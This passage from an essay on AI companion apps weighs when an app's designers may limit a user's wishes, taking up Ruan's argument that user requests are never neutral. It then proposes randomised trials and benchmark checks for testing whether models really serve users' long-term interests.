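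Ruan replies that giving people what they ask for isn't neutral, because their requests depend on what they can afford, what they are used to and which systems have shaped their wants. Ruan also argues that if value judgements aren't made openly, where everyone can contest them, companies will make them in private. This argument is persuasive about defaults, because an app must either message Colin first or wait for him to write, and somebody has to choose which. It is less persuasive as a reason to overrule him, since officials can be open about their values and still be wrong about his life.

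The objection is much weaker against limits on what the app does to Colin than against limits on what Colin may do. A rule against pleading restrains the company and takes away nothing he asked for. Refusing him another hour seems acceptable if he requested that limit beforehand. Otherwise it would need strong evidence of serious harm, which the short trials don't provide for most users. Severe isolation is the hardest case, because the app may be making it worse while also being his only source of companionship. Even then, it is easier to defend an app that keeps suggesting that he contact other people than one that cuts him off.

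### Tests that researchers could run now

Researchers can test whether a model predicts what individual users would want after more experience, even though nobody can check what all of humanity would want after ideal reflection. They could ask users how much time they want to spend with a companion app and have a model predict how each would answer after two weeks without it. The users would then take the two weeks off and answer again. If the model's predictions were no closer to the later answers than the users' first answers were, developers would have no reason to put the model's judgement ahead of the users' own.

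To test assistance games, researchers should replace the simulated users with people who aren't sure what they want. They could randomly decide whether an app asks a question or acts on its best guess, then find out a month later how people's evenings and friendships have changed. They shouldn't judge the app only by whether it carried out the original request, since the request itself may have been a mistake.

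Researchers can also test norms and personal goals in randomised trials. They could give some users an app that follows the company's rules, and others the same app with rules written by a panel that included lonely people. In a separate trial, they could offer half of new users the chance to set a goal. They should compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, because people who choose to set goals probably differ from those who don't.

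Benchmarks themselves need to be tested. Researchers could assign people at random to the ten models in ImpactBench and check whether those using the higher-scoring models were doing better after three months. Ten models would give only a rough answer, so researchers would do better to also vary one behaviour within a single model, such as how often it encourages people to see friends. If a behaviour that experts approve of made no difference to users, it should count for less in the score.

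Ruan recommends trials in which some people don't use the system at all. For a companion app, researchers could put half of new applicants on a three-month waiting list, since taking the app away from someone who already depends on it could be cruel. Both groups would then spend a week without the app. If the users found the week harder to fill than the waiting-list group did, or had fewer people to call, the app had probably reduced their ability to live differently, however highly they rated it.
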